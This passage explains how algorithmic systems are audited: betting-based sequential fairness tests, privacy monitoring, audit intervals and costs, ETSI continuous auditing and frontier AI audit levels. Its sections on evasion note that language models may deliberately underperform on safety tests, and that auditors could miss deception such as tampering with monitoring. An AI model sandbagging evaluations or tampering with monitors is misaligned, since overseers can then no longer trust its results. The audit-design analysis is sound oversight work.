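Suppose that, later, only the first group's applicant has succeeded in 34 pairs, and only the second group's in 15. The wealth is now 17.3. If the first group's applicant succeeds in the next unequal pair, the wealth rises to 20.8 and the auditor raises an alarm. If those 50 unequal pairs had split evenly, the wealth would have been only 0.36.

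The size of the stake strongly affects how soon the auditor finds a fault. With the same 35 wins and 15 losses, a stake of 0.4 would have produced a wealth of 61, but a stake of 0.9 would have left less than 0.00001, because each loss removes 90% of the wealth. Chugg and colleagues set the stake with an automatic rule that starts at zero, learns from earlier pairs and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. A badly chosen stake delays the alarm but can't raise the chance of a false one, as long as the auditor sets each stake before seeing the result it applies to.

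They also show that, for a real gap of Δ, the average number of pairs before an alarm is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

By this formula, finding a gap of 5 percentage points takes nearly five times as many pairs as finding one of 10 points. Cutting the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% increases the number of pairs needed for the 10-point gap by only about a fifth.

An auditor who wants to ignore tiny gaps can set a tolerance. They then split the wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from the difference in results before each bet. Detection can take much longer if the real gap is just over the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points takes roughly fifty times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance.

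If the money for the audit runs out before an alarm, Chugg and colleagues allow one last step. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and reports a gap if the wealth is at least U/α. At the 5% level, a wealth of 10 would then have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm. This step is statistically valid if the auditor does it only once and collects no more data, but an operator might reasonably object to a public finding that depended on a random draw.

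The method also works if the system becomes unfair partway through. In one experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting kept its false-alarm rate within the limit. The tests with a halving level sometimes had a false-alarm rate above 10%, the highest limit in the experiment, because they rely on the data not changing over time. But betting guarantees eventual detection only if the gap lasts. If the groups' results move apart and then come back together, the auditor may never raise an alarm.

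### Many groups, and cases chosen along the way

Auditors usually compare more than two groups, or several regions or products. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, run a separate betting game on each stream of data and compare ways of combining the games. The usual way is a Bonferroni correction, which raises an alarm when the wealth in any one of k games reaches k/α. The alternatives are to average or multiply the wealth across the games and raise an alarm when the result reaches 1/α. The next table shows two invented audits of ten streams at the 5% level.

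| Rule | One stream at 200, nine at 0.5 | All ten streams at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest wealth (alarm at 200) | 200: alarm | 1.5: none |
| Average wealth (alarm at 20) | 20.5: alarm | 1.5: none |
| Product of all wealth (alarm at 20) | 0.4: none | 57.7: alarm |

The product is best at finding a small fault that affects every stream, but it can miss a severe fault in just one. The average is never slower than the Bonferroni rule, because if one of ten games reaches 200, the average is at least 20. Bharti and colleagues also construct a balanced test. Its time to an alarm grows with the number of streams no faster than the Bonferroni rule's when few streams are faulty, and shrinks as streams are added when many are faulty.

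Multiplying is valid only if the streams are independent. An auditor who used women as one group and women over 50 as another would count some evidence twice. Whichever rule the auditor uses, an alarm means only that something is wrong in at least one stream, so finding out which takes more work.

Zhou and colleagues extend betting to auditors who choose each case based on earlier ones, as people do when they search for a system's weak spots. Their test checks whether the system's average score falls below a set threshold on any kind of case that makes up at least 5% of the total. They tried it, with a threshold of 83%, on a language-model system that extracts facts about housing, substance use and similar matters from patients' notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

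Some of their audits reached a conclusion after only about 20 cases. To see how, suppose the auditor suspects one category and bets that its accuracy is 63% (an invented figure), not 83%. Each error then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the category's real accuracy is 58%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 18 cases. An automatic auditor found such categories without being told which they were, and sampled the least accurate ones most.

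This speed depends on when the auditor starts betting. During a long fair period, the auditor's wealth usually shrinks, as it did to 0.36 in the lending example, and winnings after a later fault must first make up that loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a version that divides the starting wealth among many possible start dates, so that some of it has not yet been bet when a fault appears.

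Passing a system is harder than failing it. A proof shows that until the auditor has used up a search budget set at the start, no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system. In simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weak spot. Such a pass shows only that this auditor's search found nothing, which is weak evidence that the system has no weak spot if the search was poor.

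Other researchers have adapted the method to different kinds of model. Bharti and colleagues cite tests by Richter and colleagues for changes in a language model's behavior. *Bet on Features* (2026) applies betting to models that forecast quantiles, such as the amount that a patient's costs have a 90% chance of staying below.

### Comparing a system before and after an update

Betting can reveal that a system is unfair, but an operator may want to know whether an update made it less unfair than before. The obvious way is to keep a copy of the old model and run both versions on the same new cases. Ceross and Zhu examine this in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They measure the change as

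D = average over all periods of (|gap in the updated model| − |gap in the old model|)

so a negative D means that the update reduced the gap. In their main example, the gap is the difference between two groups' true-positive rates. A true-positive rate is the share of people with some outcome, such as a disease, whom the model correctly identifies.

The vertical bars introduce a bias by making negative gaps positive. Suppose the old model's rate is 50% in both groups. In any sample, one group will do slightly better by chance, and since every such difference counts as a positive gap, the old model will look unfair on average. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, its estimated gap will average 2 points, even though its real gap is zero. If the updated model's rates are 50% and 55%, its real gap is far enough from zero that the bias hardly matters. The estimated increase in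 the gap will therefore average only about 3 points, although the real increase is 5.

Collecting the same amount of data in each of ten periods makes the estimate vary less from audit to audit, but it still centres on 3, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. Including more people in each period would reduce the bias.

Ceross and Zhu then tested different ways of calculating the margin of error around D. The bootstrap resamples the audit's cases thousands of times, and the percentile interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting values of D. The basic interval flips this range around the estimate. If the estimate is −2.0 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0.0, the basic interval runs from −4.0 to −0.8. The two are equally wide, but an auditor who declares a reduction when the whole interval is below −0.5 would declare one only with the basic interval.

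They applied these intervals to 2,000 simulated audits in which the real change was known. Each audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. The last row uses a variant that resamples fewer cases.

| Interval | Contains the real change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Wrong share of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
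| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

On the same data, the basic interval produced about five times as many conclusions as the percentile interval, and a larger share of them were wrong. Thirteen of its 43 errors indicated a reduction that hadn't happened. This is probably the worst kind of error, because it could lead an operator to stop looking for the problem.

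Ceross and Zhu chose this setting after seeing earlier results. The percentile interval is not always better than the basic interval. In the example with a real increase of 5 points, the percentile interval contained the real change in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for the basic interval. The basic interval also detected the increase more often, in 1,808 of 2,000 audits compared with 1,161, and neither interval led to a wrong conclusion. A more cautious interval, mathematically guaranteed to contain the real change at least 95% of the time, was inconclusive in all 2,000.

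A valid 95% interval limits wrong conclusions to 5% of all audits, but the error rate among audits that reach a conclusion can be higher. If 90 of 100 audits are inconclusive and 3 are wrong, then 3 of the 10 published conclusions, or 30%, are wrong. An auditor should therefore choose the interval and the margin before seeing the results, and should support the choice with tests that report both error rates.

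A finding that the gap between groups narrowed can be correct and still mislead. In an example with census data, Ceross and Zhu compared models' false-positive rates for Black and White people. Updating the models narrowed the average gap by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both cases. Auditors should therefore also report each group's rates and state which population the weights represent.

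### Which updates leave a finding intact

An auditor who could establish in advance which updates would not affect a finding could skip some tests after an update. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) develops a theory of how to do this. The operator tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to work out which of those models have the same value of the audited property as the current one. Ajarra and Basu call this subset the prospect class.

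Their main property is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the current model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, a new model that approves 70% and 60% has the same 10-point difference. The new model therefore belongs to the prospect class, even though it decides many people's cases differently. An auditor who had also made a promise about error rates would have to check those separately.

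Ajarra and Basu distinguish a weak audit, which has to find only one suitable model, from a strong audit, which has to find them all. If the operator lists N possible models, they show that a weak audit needs a number of cases on the order of

(18/ε²) × log(8N/δ)

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Taken at face value, with 1,000 models, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 86,000 cases. A million models would need only 58% more. Halving the acceptable error would quadruple the number.

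This is an upper limit, so fewer cases may be enough. Still, estimating the approval gap of a single known model to within 5 points takes about 770 people from each group. Clearing a long list of updates in advance therefore makes sense only if the operator will use many of them, or if using an unsuitable one even briefly would do serious harm.

When the list is infinite, the number of cases depends on how many different patterns of decisions the models can produce across the two groups. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of this, the SP dimension, and conclude that the audit is possible only if it is finite. If the operator may switch to any model at all, no sample is large enough, because a new model could match the old one on every sampled case and differ everywhere else. (Part of their argument about the SP dimension assumes that a model's decisions in one group can vary freely from its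 decisions in the other, which isn't true of every set of models.)

Their experiments offer limited support. On a dataset about criminal defendants and another about students, they replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, they report that the parity estimate was off by 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students, even though they state that the errors stayed below half a point.

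Yan and Zhang had earlier required an updated model to keep the same predictions on a set of audited cases. Ajarra and Basu argue that those cases determine so much about the model that the operator could hardly change anything. The theory instead requires only that the audited property stay the same, which leaves the operator free to improve the model.

### Small screenings in place of repeated full audits

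If the auditor can't clear updates in advance, repeated testing is still necessary, but each test doesn't have to be large. The best demonstration of this comes from privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data barely affects the probability of any output. For databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set E of possible outputs, it must satisfy

P(output from x is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(output from x′ is in E)

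where a smaller ε means stronger privacy (it is not the ε in Ajarra and Basu's formula). An auditor can run the algorithm many times on both databases and count how often the output falls in E. If the counts break the inequality by more than chance would explain, the algorithm leaks more than its operator promised.

*Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2025) considers an algorithm that its operator may change at any time. Repeating a full audit at each of 100 dates with a Bonferroni correction is inefficient because each test has to meet a much stricter standard and ignores the evidence from every earlier date.

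They run a small screening at each date instead, and turn its result into a score z, the size of the apparent violation divided by its standard error. Then they add up the latest scores over windows of every possible length L and take the largest value of

(sum of the last L scores) / (L^β × T^(1/2−β))

T is the planned number of dates, and the recommended β is 1/4. Suppose T is 100 and every screening gives a score of 1.5, which is unremarkable by itself. One screening produces a value of 0.47, but sixteen in a row produce 3.79, because a real fault adds up over time while random errors tend to cancel. Short windows detect a severe new fault quickly, and long windows detect a slight fault that has persisted. The auditor can calculate the alarm threshold in advance by simulation, and the threshold accounts for the method's testing of every window at every date.

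In the experiments, the algorithm changed at date 50, and each screening used 750 runs on each database. Six of the changes broke the privacy promise, and the method eventually detected each of them in all 100 simulations. Two other changes were harmless, and their false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The worst violation triggered alarms almost immediately, while slighter ones took longer.

Askin and colleagues contrast their 750 runs with earlier auditing tools that used up to 500,000 or 10.7 million runs for a single audit. At 750 runs each, 100 screenings use 75,000 runs, less than a sixth of the lower figure. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since the researchers gave it databases and outputs that were likely to reveal each fault. An auditor who doesn't know where to look would have to monitor several possibilities at once and divide the false-alarm limit among them. When the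 researchers did this with four sets of outputs, one set was almost useless alone, but the combined test still detected the change quickly.

The same principle should help with fairness audits, because a small gap that persists for a year leaves some evidence in every month's sample. But Askin and colleagues didn't test that, and their false-alarm limit is only approximate unless each screening is large. Betting also accumulates evidence over time, and its false-alarm limit is exact for samples of any size.

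### When the assumptions fail

All these methods rely on facts about the data that the auditor can't establish by calculation. The main ones are how people enter the sample, when their outcomes become known, and whether the auditor knows which group they belong to.

An unrepresentative sample can show a gap between two groups when none exists. Suppose one branch of a lender approves 70% of applicants and another approves 40%, and both treat the two groups alike. If the first group's files come mostly from the 70% branch and the second group's mostly from the 40% branch, the auditor's wealth will grow until it triggers a false alarm, and collecting more data makes that alarm more likely.

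Chugg and colleagues correct for such sampling by weighting each case by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The auditor has to know both shares or have reliable limits on the error in any estimate. Large weights also require smaller bets, so the audit takes longer. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where the range of valid bets shrinks if the auditor rarely asks some of the questions.

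Repeated cases cause a different error. In the lending example, an auditor who counted one favourable pair 17 times would reach a wealth of 22 and raise an alarm on the evidence of two people. This could happen if the same people apply repeatedly and the auditor treats every application as new. Ceross and Zhu's comparison also requires that the operator not use the audit cases for training or for deciding when to update. It needs a fixed end date too, so the auditor can't stop early because the results look clear, as they could with betting.

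Delayed outcomes limit what an auditor can test. The auditor can compare approval rates immediately, but must wait much longer to learn whether the lender approves equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. Whether refused applicants would have repaid may never be known. Early records can also mislead, because a borrower can default on a two-year loan in the second month but can't finish repaying it by then. If one group tends to take out longer loans, that alone will make the groups look different. The auditor can compare all loans at the same age, say twelve months, but any alarm will then be about decisions the lender made a year earlier.

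Missing group labels can be the hardest problem, because many operators don't record ethnicity or disability. An auditor might guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Random errors in these guesses make a real gap look smaller, but they don't create a gap where none exists. If the groups are equally large and the auditor gets 20% of each wrong at random, a real gap of 10 points looks like 6, and by the betting formula the audit takes about three times as long.

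Missing labels are a worse problem if they are related to the decision. Suppose a lender approves half of both groups, but half of the refused applicants in the second group don't answer the question about ethnicity. Among those who do answer, the second group's approval rate is 67%, and the auditor finds a 17-point gap that doesn't exist. Neither a Bonferroni correction nor betting protects against this, since both limit only the false alarms that come from chance. The auditor would have to find out who didn't answer, for example by following up with a random sample of them, before trusting any alarm.

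## Choosing between fixed schedules, continuous checks and checks triggered by change

An auditor who controls false alarms still has to decide when to test. Each of the four options has its own drawbacks and can miss different problems.

| | One-off check before release | Scheduled audit | Continuous audit | Change-triggered audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the auditor finds a fault | None for faults present at release, no limit for later ones | Half the interval on average, plus the length of the audit | The time it takes to collect enough cases | The length of the audit |
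| Depth | Can be great, with controlled tests | Can be great, with interviews and past records | Limited to what software can measure | Usually limited to the part that changed |
| Cost | One payment | Rises with the number of audits | High at the start, then low for each check | Rises with the number of changes |
| Independence | An outsider can choose the tests, but the operator is waiting to release | An outsider can choose the tests and samples | Often weak, because the operator runs the measuring software | Depends on the operator reporting its changes |
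| Faults it tends to miss | Anything that starts after release | Faults that start and end between audits | Faults for which nobody defined a measure | Gradual drift, and changes that aren't on the list |

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an auditor examines a system every T months and finds every fault present at the time. A fault that starts just after an audit lasts nearly T months before the next one, while a fault that starts just before an audit hardly lasts at all. If faults are equally likely to start at any time, the average wait is therefore half the interval. If each audit takes d months,

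mean delay = T/2 + d

A change in how a system weights its signals waits an average of six months for the next audit if audits are yearly, and about two weeks if they are monthly, not counting the time needed to do the audit and report the results. Traditional audits typically happen every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, so the average wait is three to six months.

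Real auditors miss some faults. If each audit has a probability p of finding a fault, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, the auditor needs 1/p audits on average. The formula becomes

mean delay = T × (1/p − 1/2) + d

With a thorough yearly audit that finds 90% of faults, a fault goes undetected for an average of 7.3 months. With a light monthly audit that finds only 30%, the average is 2.8 months. Frequent light checks seem better only if they miss faults by chance, because a check that measures the wrong thing will miss the same fault every month.

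Some faults also end before the next scheduled audit. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update was in use for about five days. A yearly audit on a random date would have had a 1.4% chance of falling within those days, and a monthly audit about a 16% chance.

A continuous audit has no fixed interval, but the auditor still has to wait for evidence. In the earlier lending example, the auditor needed 1,570 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. A small lender with 300 applicants from each group a month would need more than five months to reach that number, however often the software ran. Continuous auditing therefore saves the most time on systems that make many decisions, such as feeds.

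### What more frequent audits cost

Suppose an audit costs €20,000 and takes half a month. A new fault starts once a year on average and does €30,000 of harm a month until the auditor finds it and the operator corrects it.

| Time between audits | Cost of audits per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | €20,000 | €195,000 | €215,000 |
| 6 months | €40,000 | €105,000 | €145,000 |
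| 4 months | €60,000 | €75,000 | €135,000 |
| 3 months | €80,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| 1 month | €240,000 | €30,000 | €270,000 |

An audit every four months has the lowest combined cost of fees and harm. Yearly audits would save €40,000 in fees but allow €120,000 more harm. Monthly audits would add €180,000 in fees and prevent only €45,000 of harm.

More generally, let C be the cost of an audit, f the number of faults a year and H the harm a fault does each month. A year of audits costs 12C/T, and the waiting does fHT/2 of harm. The total is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

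best interval in months = √(24C / (f × H))

Because of the square root, the harm has to quadruple before it's worth auditing twice as often.

The best audit interval also depends on who bears the harm. If only a tenth of it falls on the operator, through complaints and lost customers, the best interval for the operator is 12.6 months. An operator who honestly calculated its own costs could therefore choose yearly audits, while a regulator who counted everyone's losses would want three a year.

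Adding a continuous check can lower the total. Suppose an automatic check finds half of all faults within half a month but can't detect the others. The full audits then have half as many faults to find, so their best interval lengthens to nearly six months. With two full audits a year, fees and harm come to €100,000, which is €35,000 less than the best total in the table. The automatic check is worth having if it costs less than that difference. But if the operator cancelled the full audits to pay for it, half the faults might never be found.

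### Which changes should start an audit

A change-triggered audit doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled date, but the change is already affecting people while the auditor works. If the operator holds the change back until the auditor has finished, the audit becomes a pre-deployment check, which protects users from bad changes but also delays good ones.

It is easy to choose a trigger that misses gradual change. According to Mick's record, the size of X's weight on a predicted "not interested" tap grew in four steps of 10%, 10%, 1.5% and 5% between August and December 2026. A rule that started an audit only when a weight changed by more than 10% in one step would not have started one for any of these steps, although the weight ended up 29% larger. If the rule had compared each new value with the value at the last audit, it would have started an audit at the second step, when the total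 change reached 21%.

A rule about one weight can still miss a change in that weight's influence, as it would have in the invented year of six approved changes. A rule that triggered an audit when any signal that started below a 30% share reached that level would have done so after the fourth change, when replies reached 33%.

A full audit after each of the six changes would cost €120,000 at the price above. A full audit after every change would be impossible for a system like LinkedIn's tuner, which could change the weights every hour. The operator can instead run a short automatic test after every change and call in the auditor if the result crosses a limit. Drift also needs a measured trigger, since it leaves no entry in a change log. For example, Liu proposes watching the ratio of assessed value to sale price in Cook County.

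### How a continuous audit runs

Continuous auditing began in accounting. Groomer and Murthy introduced the idea in 1989 to give auditors information almost as soon as events happened. At about the same time, Vasarhelyi and Halper developed a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that monitored the company's billing data and raised alarms. Billing suits this approach because software can check whether an invoice matches an order. Before software can check whether a feed gives replies too much weight, someone has to decide what "too much" means and how to measure it.

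ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, adapts the idea to AI. ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU officially recognises as European standards organisations. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator gathers the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into a measure with a threshold and a frequency, and writes these into a file that software can read.
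3. Interested parties review and approve the file. They repeat this only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.
4. A cycle starts at a set time, when the operator deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as drift.
5. Software collects evidence, such as logs, model parameters and samples of data, and calculates each measure.
6. Software compares the results with the thresholds and writes a report.
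7. If the results are within the thresholds, the system gets or keeps its conformity status. If not, the body responsible for the status withdraws or adjusts it.
8. The operator corrects the fault, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

This combines three of the options in the comparison, since a cycle can start on a set date, after a change, or in response to what the software measures. "Continuous" checks can also be quite infrequent. In one of ETSI's two worked examples, an assistant summarises customers' support tickets, and software scans its output for personal data every week and whenever a new version is released. The assistant passes because the measured rate is 0.3%, below the limit of 0.5% of outputs and log entries. By the delay formula, a leak that started between releases would last three and a half days on average before the next scan.

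The other example concerns a model that forecasts an online shop's sales. Every day, software compares current data with the data used for training, using the population stability index:

PSI = sum over all categories of (current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

Suppose a feed's ranking model was trained on posts that were 50% text, 30% photos and 20% video, and posts are now 30% text, 30% photos and 40% video. The three categories contribute 0.102, 0 and 0.139, so the index is 0.241. ETSI cites a common rule that values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate major drift. In the sales example, the team sets its limit at 0.20. The index stays above the limit for three days and reaches 0.27, so the report marks the system as temporarily non-conformant and gives the operator eight days to retrain it on recent data.

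The invented feed would fail at a limit of 0.20 and pass at 0.25. Its index measures only how much the posts have changed, not whether the ranking has got worse. Even a sensible limit can produce false alarms if the samples are small. For example, if an assistant leaked personal data in 0.4% of outputs and each weekly scan covered 1,000 outputs, the measured rate would exceed the 0.5% limit in about one week in five.

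An auditor could use the same procedure for signal weights. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists feature importances, which measure how much each input affects a model's output, among the evidence to collect. A feed operator could also collect each signal's share of the score and set a limit on it. The procedure could also help a company that relies on another firm's model, because ETSI allows an operator's software to query a supplier's assessment results. This would work only if the supplier agreed to publish them in a form the software can query.

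The procedure leaves a lot of control with the operator. Even when an outside auditor takes part, the operator chooses the scope, takes the lead in setting measures and thresholds, and runs the software. The auditor verifies or accepts those choices where applicable, then assesses the evidence the operator provides. ETSI also allows self-assessment, in which the operator reviews its own results and records its own conformity status. Self-assessment counts as an audit only if a separate department does the reviewing, and is otherwise monitoring.

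In its announcement, ETSI (2026) says the specification supports the duty under the EU's AI Act to keep monitoring high-risk systems once they are on the market, but the specification states that the Act doesn't require this particular method. Evidence of how well the method works is still limited. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept trial on a single system, which answers questions about medical images. Fraunhofer FOKUS also recommends the method, but it played a key role in writing the specification, according to its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

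### The judgement that continuous audits depend on

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that continuous audits cannot replace one-off ones. He quotes a letter in which the Australian financial regulator APRA criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time methods to check models that change. He agrees with the criticism, but says someone still has to judge the scope, measures and thresholds on a particular day before the automatic cycle can start.

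Brown concludes that a qualified, independent person has to examine the measuring system at some point. He points out that the specification itself requires interested parties to approve the file of measures first. Without that approval, the software's reports would look reliable even though the measures might be meaningless. Adding another automatic system doesn't remove the need for a person, because if a language model checks a chatbot's answers, someone has to check the language model. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem.

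Brown runs a firm that sells such examinations, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his argument that judgement is needed is sound. Software can detect that replies make up 33% of a score when the limit is 30%, but it can't determine whether 30% was the right limit or whether the share of the score was the right thing to measure. In the health-score case, a continuous check of how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have passed for years.

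How often the judgement needs repeating is less clear. Brown says it should happen at regular intervals as well as after material changes, and he attributes this to the specification. But ETSI says that people repeat the approval only after significant changes. If the mix of applicants or posts changes gradually, no single change may seem significant, and a threshold that suited the old mix could stay in force indefinitely. A fixed expiry date for the approval would prevent this.

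Brown also argues that a company that can't competently examine a system once won't be able to design software that examines it every day. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI.

### Matching each check to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several kinds of audit, according to how fast the thing being examined changes. Governance, safety culture and incident handling change slowly, so a deep examination once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and serious incidents each trigger a separate review. Software continuously monitors settings, the behaviour of live systems and patterns of use. The paper covers the safety and security of companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the plan would suit other systems that change often.

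A feed could have a similar plan:

| What the auditor examines | How it changes | When to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, and the rules for approving changes | Slowly | Deep audit once or twice a year |
| The prediction models, the form of the scoring rule and the later adjustments | In distinct steps | Audit after each major change |
| Weights set by an automatic tuner, each signal's share of the score and the mix of posts | Hourly or daily | Continuous audit |

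In the cost formula, the best audit interval depends on the harm a fault does and the price of an audit, as well as the speed of change. A badly chosen objective may change only once in five years and still do more harm than any weight. Brundage and colleagues agree that speed of change is not enough, and say that audit frequency should also reflect risk, uncertainty and how confident the auditor needs to be.

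They also want findings to expire. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and a material change would downgrade it until an auditor had reviewed the change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system must be to count as material. For a scoring rule, an auditor could at least write the limit into the certificate, for example that no signal's share of the score may change by more than 10 percentage points.

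The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are rough estimates, and the authors stress that they are very uncertain.

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000 to $600,000 for a few weeks or months | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | $1 million or more for several months | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
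| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all such companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the third very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. Both of these levels depend on continuous access, which costs millions when it is deep enough to expose concealment. A shallower check, such as an automatic scan for personal data, may cost little to repeat.

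These prices limit how often a full audit makes sense. Suppose a level 1 audit costs $500,000 and one fault starts each year. By the earlier formula, yearly audits are best if a fault does about $83,000 of harm a month, and monthly audits are best only if it does about $12 million a month.

Frequent audits can also make the auditor more dependent on the operator. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of the leading AI companies may find it hard to stay below such a limit, because there are so few clients. For long continuous engagements at the third level, they want the money to come from someone other than the audited company. (Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit if companies bought more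 audits.)

### When the operator knows the date

An operator that knows the auditor examines its feed every March could lower the reply weight for that month and raise it again in April, so the auditor would never see the setting used for the other eleven months. Something similar can happen without any planned deception if staff correct known problems in February and put off risky launches until April.

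An auditor who picks the month at random has an 11 in 12 chance of finding the eleven-month setting in use. But random dates make ordinary faults last longer. If an audit is equally likely on every day, regardless of when the last one took place, and happens once a year on average, the mean time from the start of a fault to the next audit is twelve months, instead of six with fixed yearly audits. This is because some gaps between audits are very long, and a fault is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one.

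Choosing one random date in each calendar year reduces the mean wait to seven months. But an operator audited in January knows it won't be audited again before the next January. The auditor can address this by keeping a small chance of a second audit that year.

It may be simpler to fix the date of the audit and randomise the days it covers. If the auditor asks every March for the logs of 12 random days from the past year, a fault that lasted one month has about a 65% chance of appearing on at least one of those days. The auditor finds the fault late, and the method works only if the logs are genuine, but the operator can't prepare just by behaving well in March.

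Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs for the highest levels of assurance, and regular unannounced inspections for the fourth level. They do not present these recommendations as trial results. The arithmetic shows that surprise checks are harder to prepare for, but it does not show how much operators of scoring systems actually prepare or how they would respond to random dates.

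### When the operator knows the measure

A continuous audit has no set dates for the operator to prepare for, but the operator always knows which measures the software tracks. Suppose replies may make up at most 30% of the score. The operator could lower the weight on replies and raise the weight on quotes, which go to much the same posts. Replies would then make up less of the score, but the feed would stay nearly the same.

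Something similar happened in Li and Gao's reconstruction of X, where the August 2026 weights sharply reduced the share of replies but hardly changed the order of posts. An auditor who watched only that share would have reported a large change. (Nothing suggests that X changed its weights to satisfy an auditor.)

An automatic tuner can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the operator sets the tuner to maximise engagement while keeping replies below 30%, and replies raise engagement, the tuner will probably settle just under 30%. It may also find other signals that have the effect replies had before. The system then passes every check by a small margin, and the measure is no longer a good guide to how the feed behaves.

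Auditors can respond by changing the tests they use. Suppose 4 of an auditor's 20 tests would reveal a particular fault. If the auditor always uses the same 5 tests, an operator that has adjusted its system to them will keep passing. If the auditor instead draws 5 of the 20 at random each round, the chance that at least one reveals the fault is 72% in a single round and 92% over two. Results from different rounds are then harder to compare, so the auditor should keep a few tests constant to track changes over time.

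The audited company must not learn the tests in advance. Brundage and colleagues suggest running them where the company can't observe them and having it promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. The auditor can also plant distinctive data among the questions to detect later whether a model has learned from them. Language models add a further difficulty because they may deliberately underperform in a test to avoid crossing a safety threshold.

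In a separate deep audit, examiners who choose their own measures can look for faults that the continuous audit doesn't cover. The evidence comes from individual cases, not from a comparison of audit programmes. With both the health score and the GPT-4o update, examiners noticed problems that the usual measures hadn't detected. OpenAI released its update anyway, so a deep audit also needs someone with the authority to act on a finding that the regular measures don't support.

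## What scheduled audits have found in practice

Regulators, courts and civil rights groups have set up repeated audits of systems that score people or posts. The four programmes in the table cover feeds, hiring, advertising and lending.

| Programme | What the auditors examined | How often | Who did the work | Did anyone examine signal weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Whether very large platforms meet their legal duties, including a duty to explain their ranking | Every year | A firm that the platform hires | Mostly just the platform's description of them |
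| New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether hiring tools select people of each sex, race and ethnicity at similar rates | Every year | An independent auditor | No |
| Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department | How far the people who saw a housing advertisement differed from those eligible to see it | Every four months | Guidehouse, a consulting firm | No, only the result of delivery |
| Upstart monitorship | Whether a lending model put some groups at an avoidable disadvantage | Four reports in three years | Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm | Yes, by testing inputs and alternative models |

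### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, count 19 services in the first round of audits, which ended in 2024, and 23 in the second, a year later.

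The EU's audit rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, require each audit to cover a period that starts no later than the end of the previous period. The auditor therefore has to judge a whole year, with no gap between years. This should be better than a snapshot, because the audit would still cover a fault that began in September and ended in January.

For each legal duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions. Under the rules as given by Eurlexa, "positive" means the auditor is reasonably sure the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor recommends improvements or remarks on the platform's benchmarks. The third is "negative", and a single negative makes the opinion on the whole service negative. Google reports that its auditor found its five services compliant on 331 of 352 duties in the second round, or 94%, yet all five got a negative overall opinion. Readers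 therefore learn little from the overall opinion and more from the opinions on each duty.

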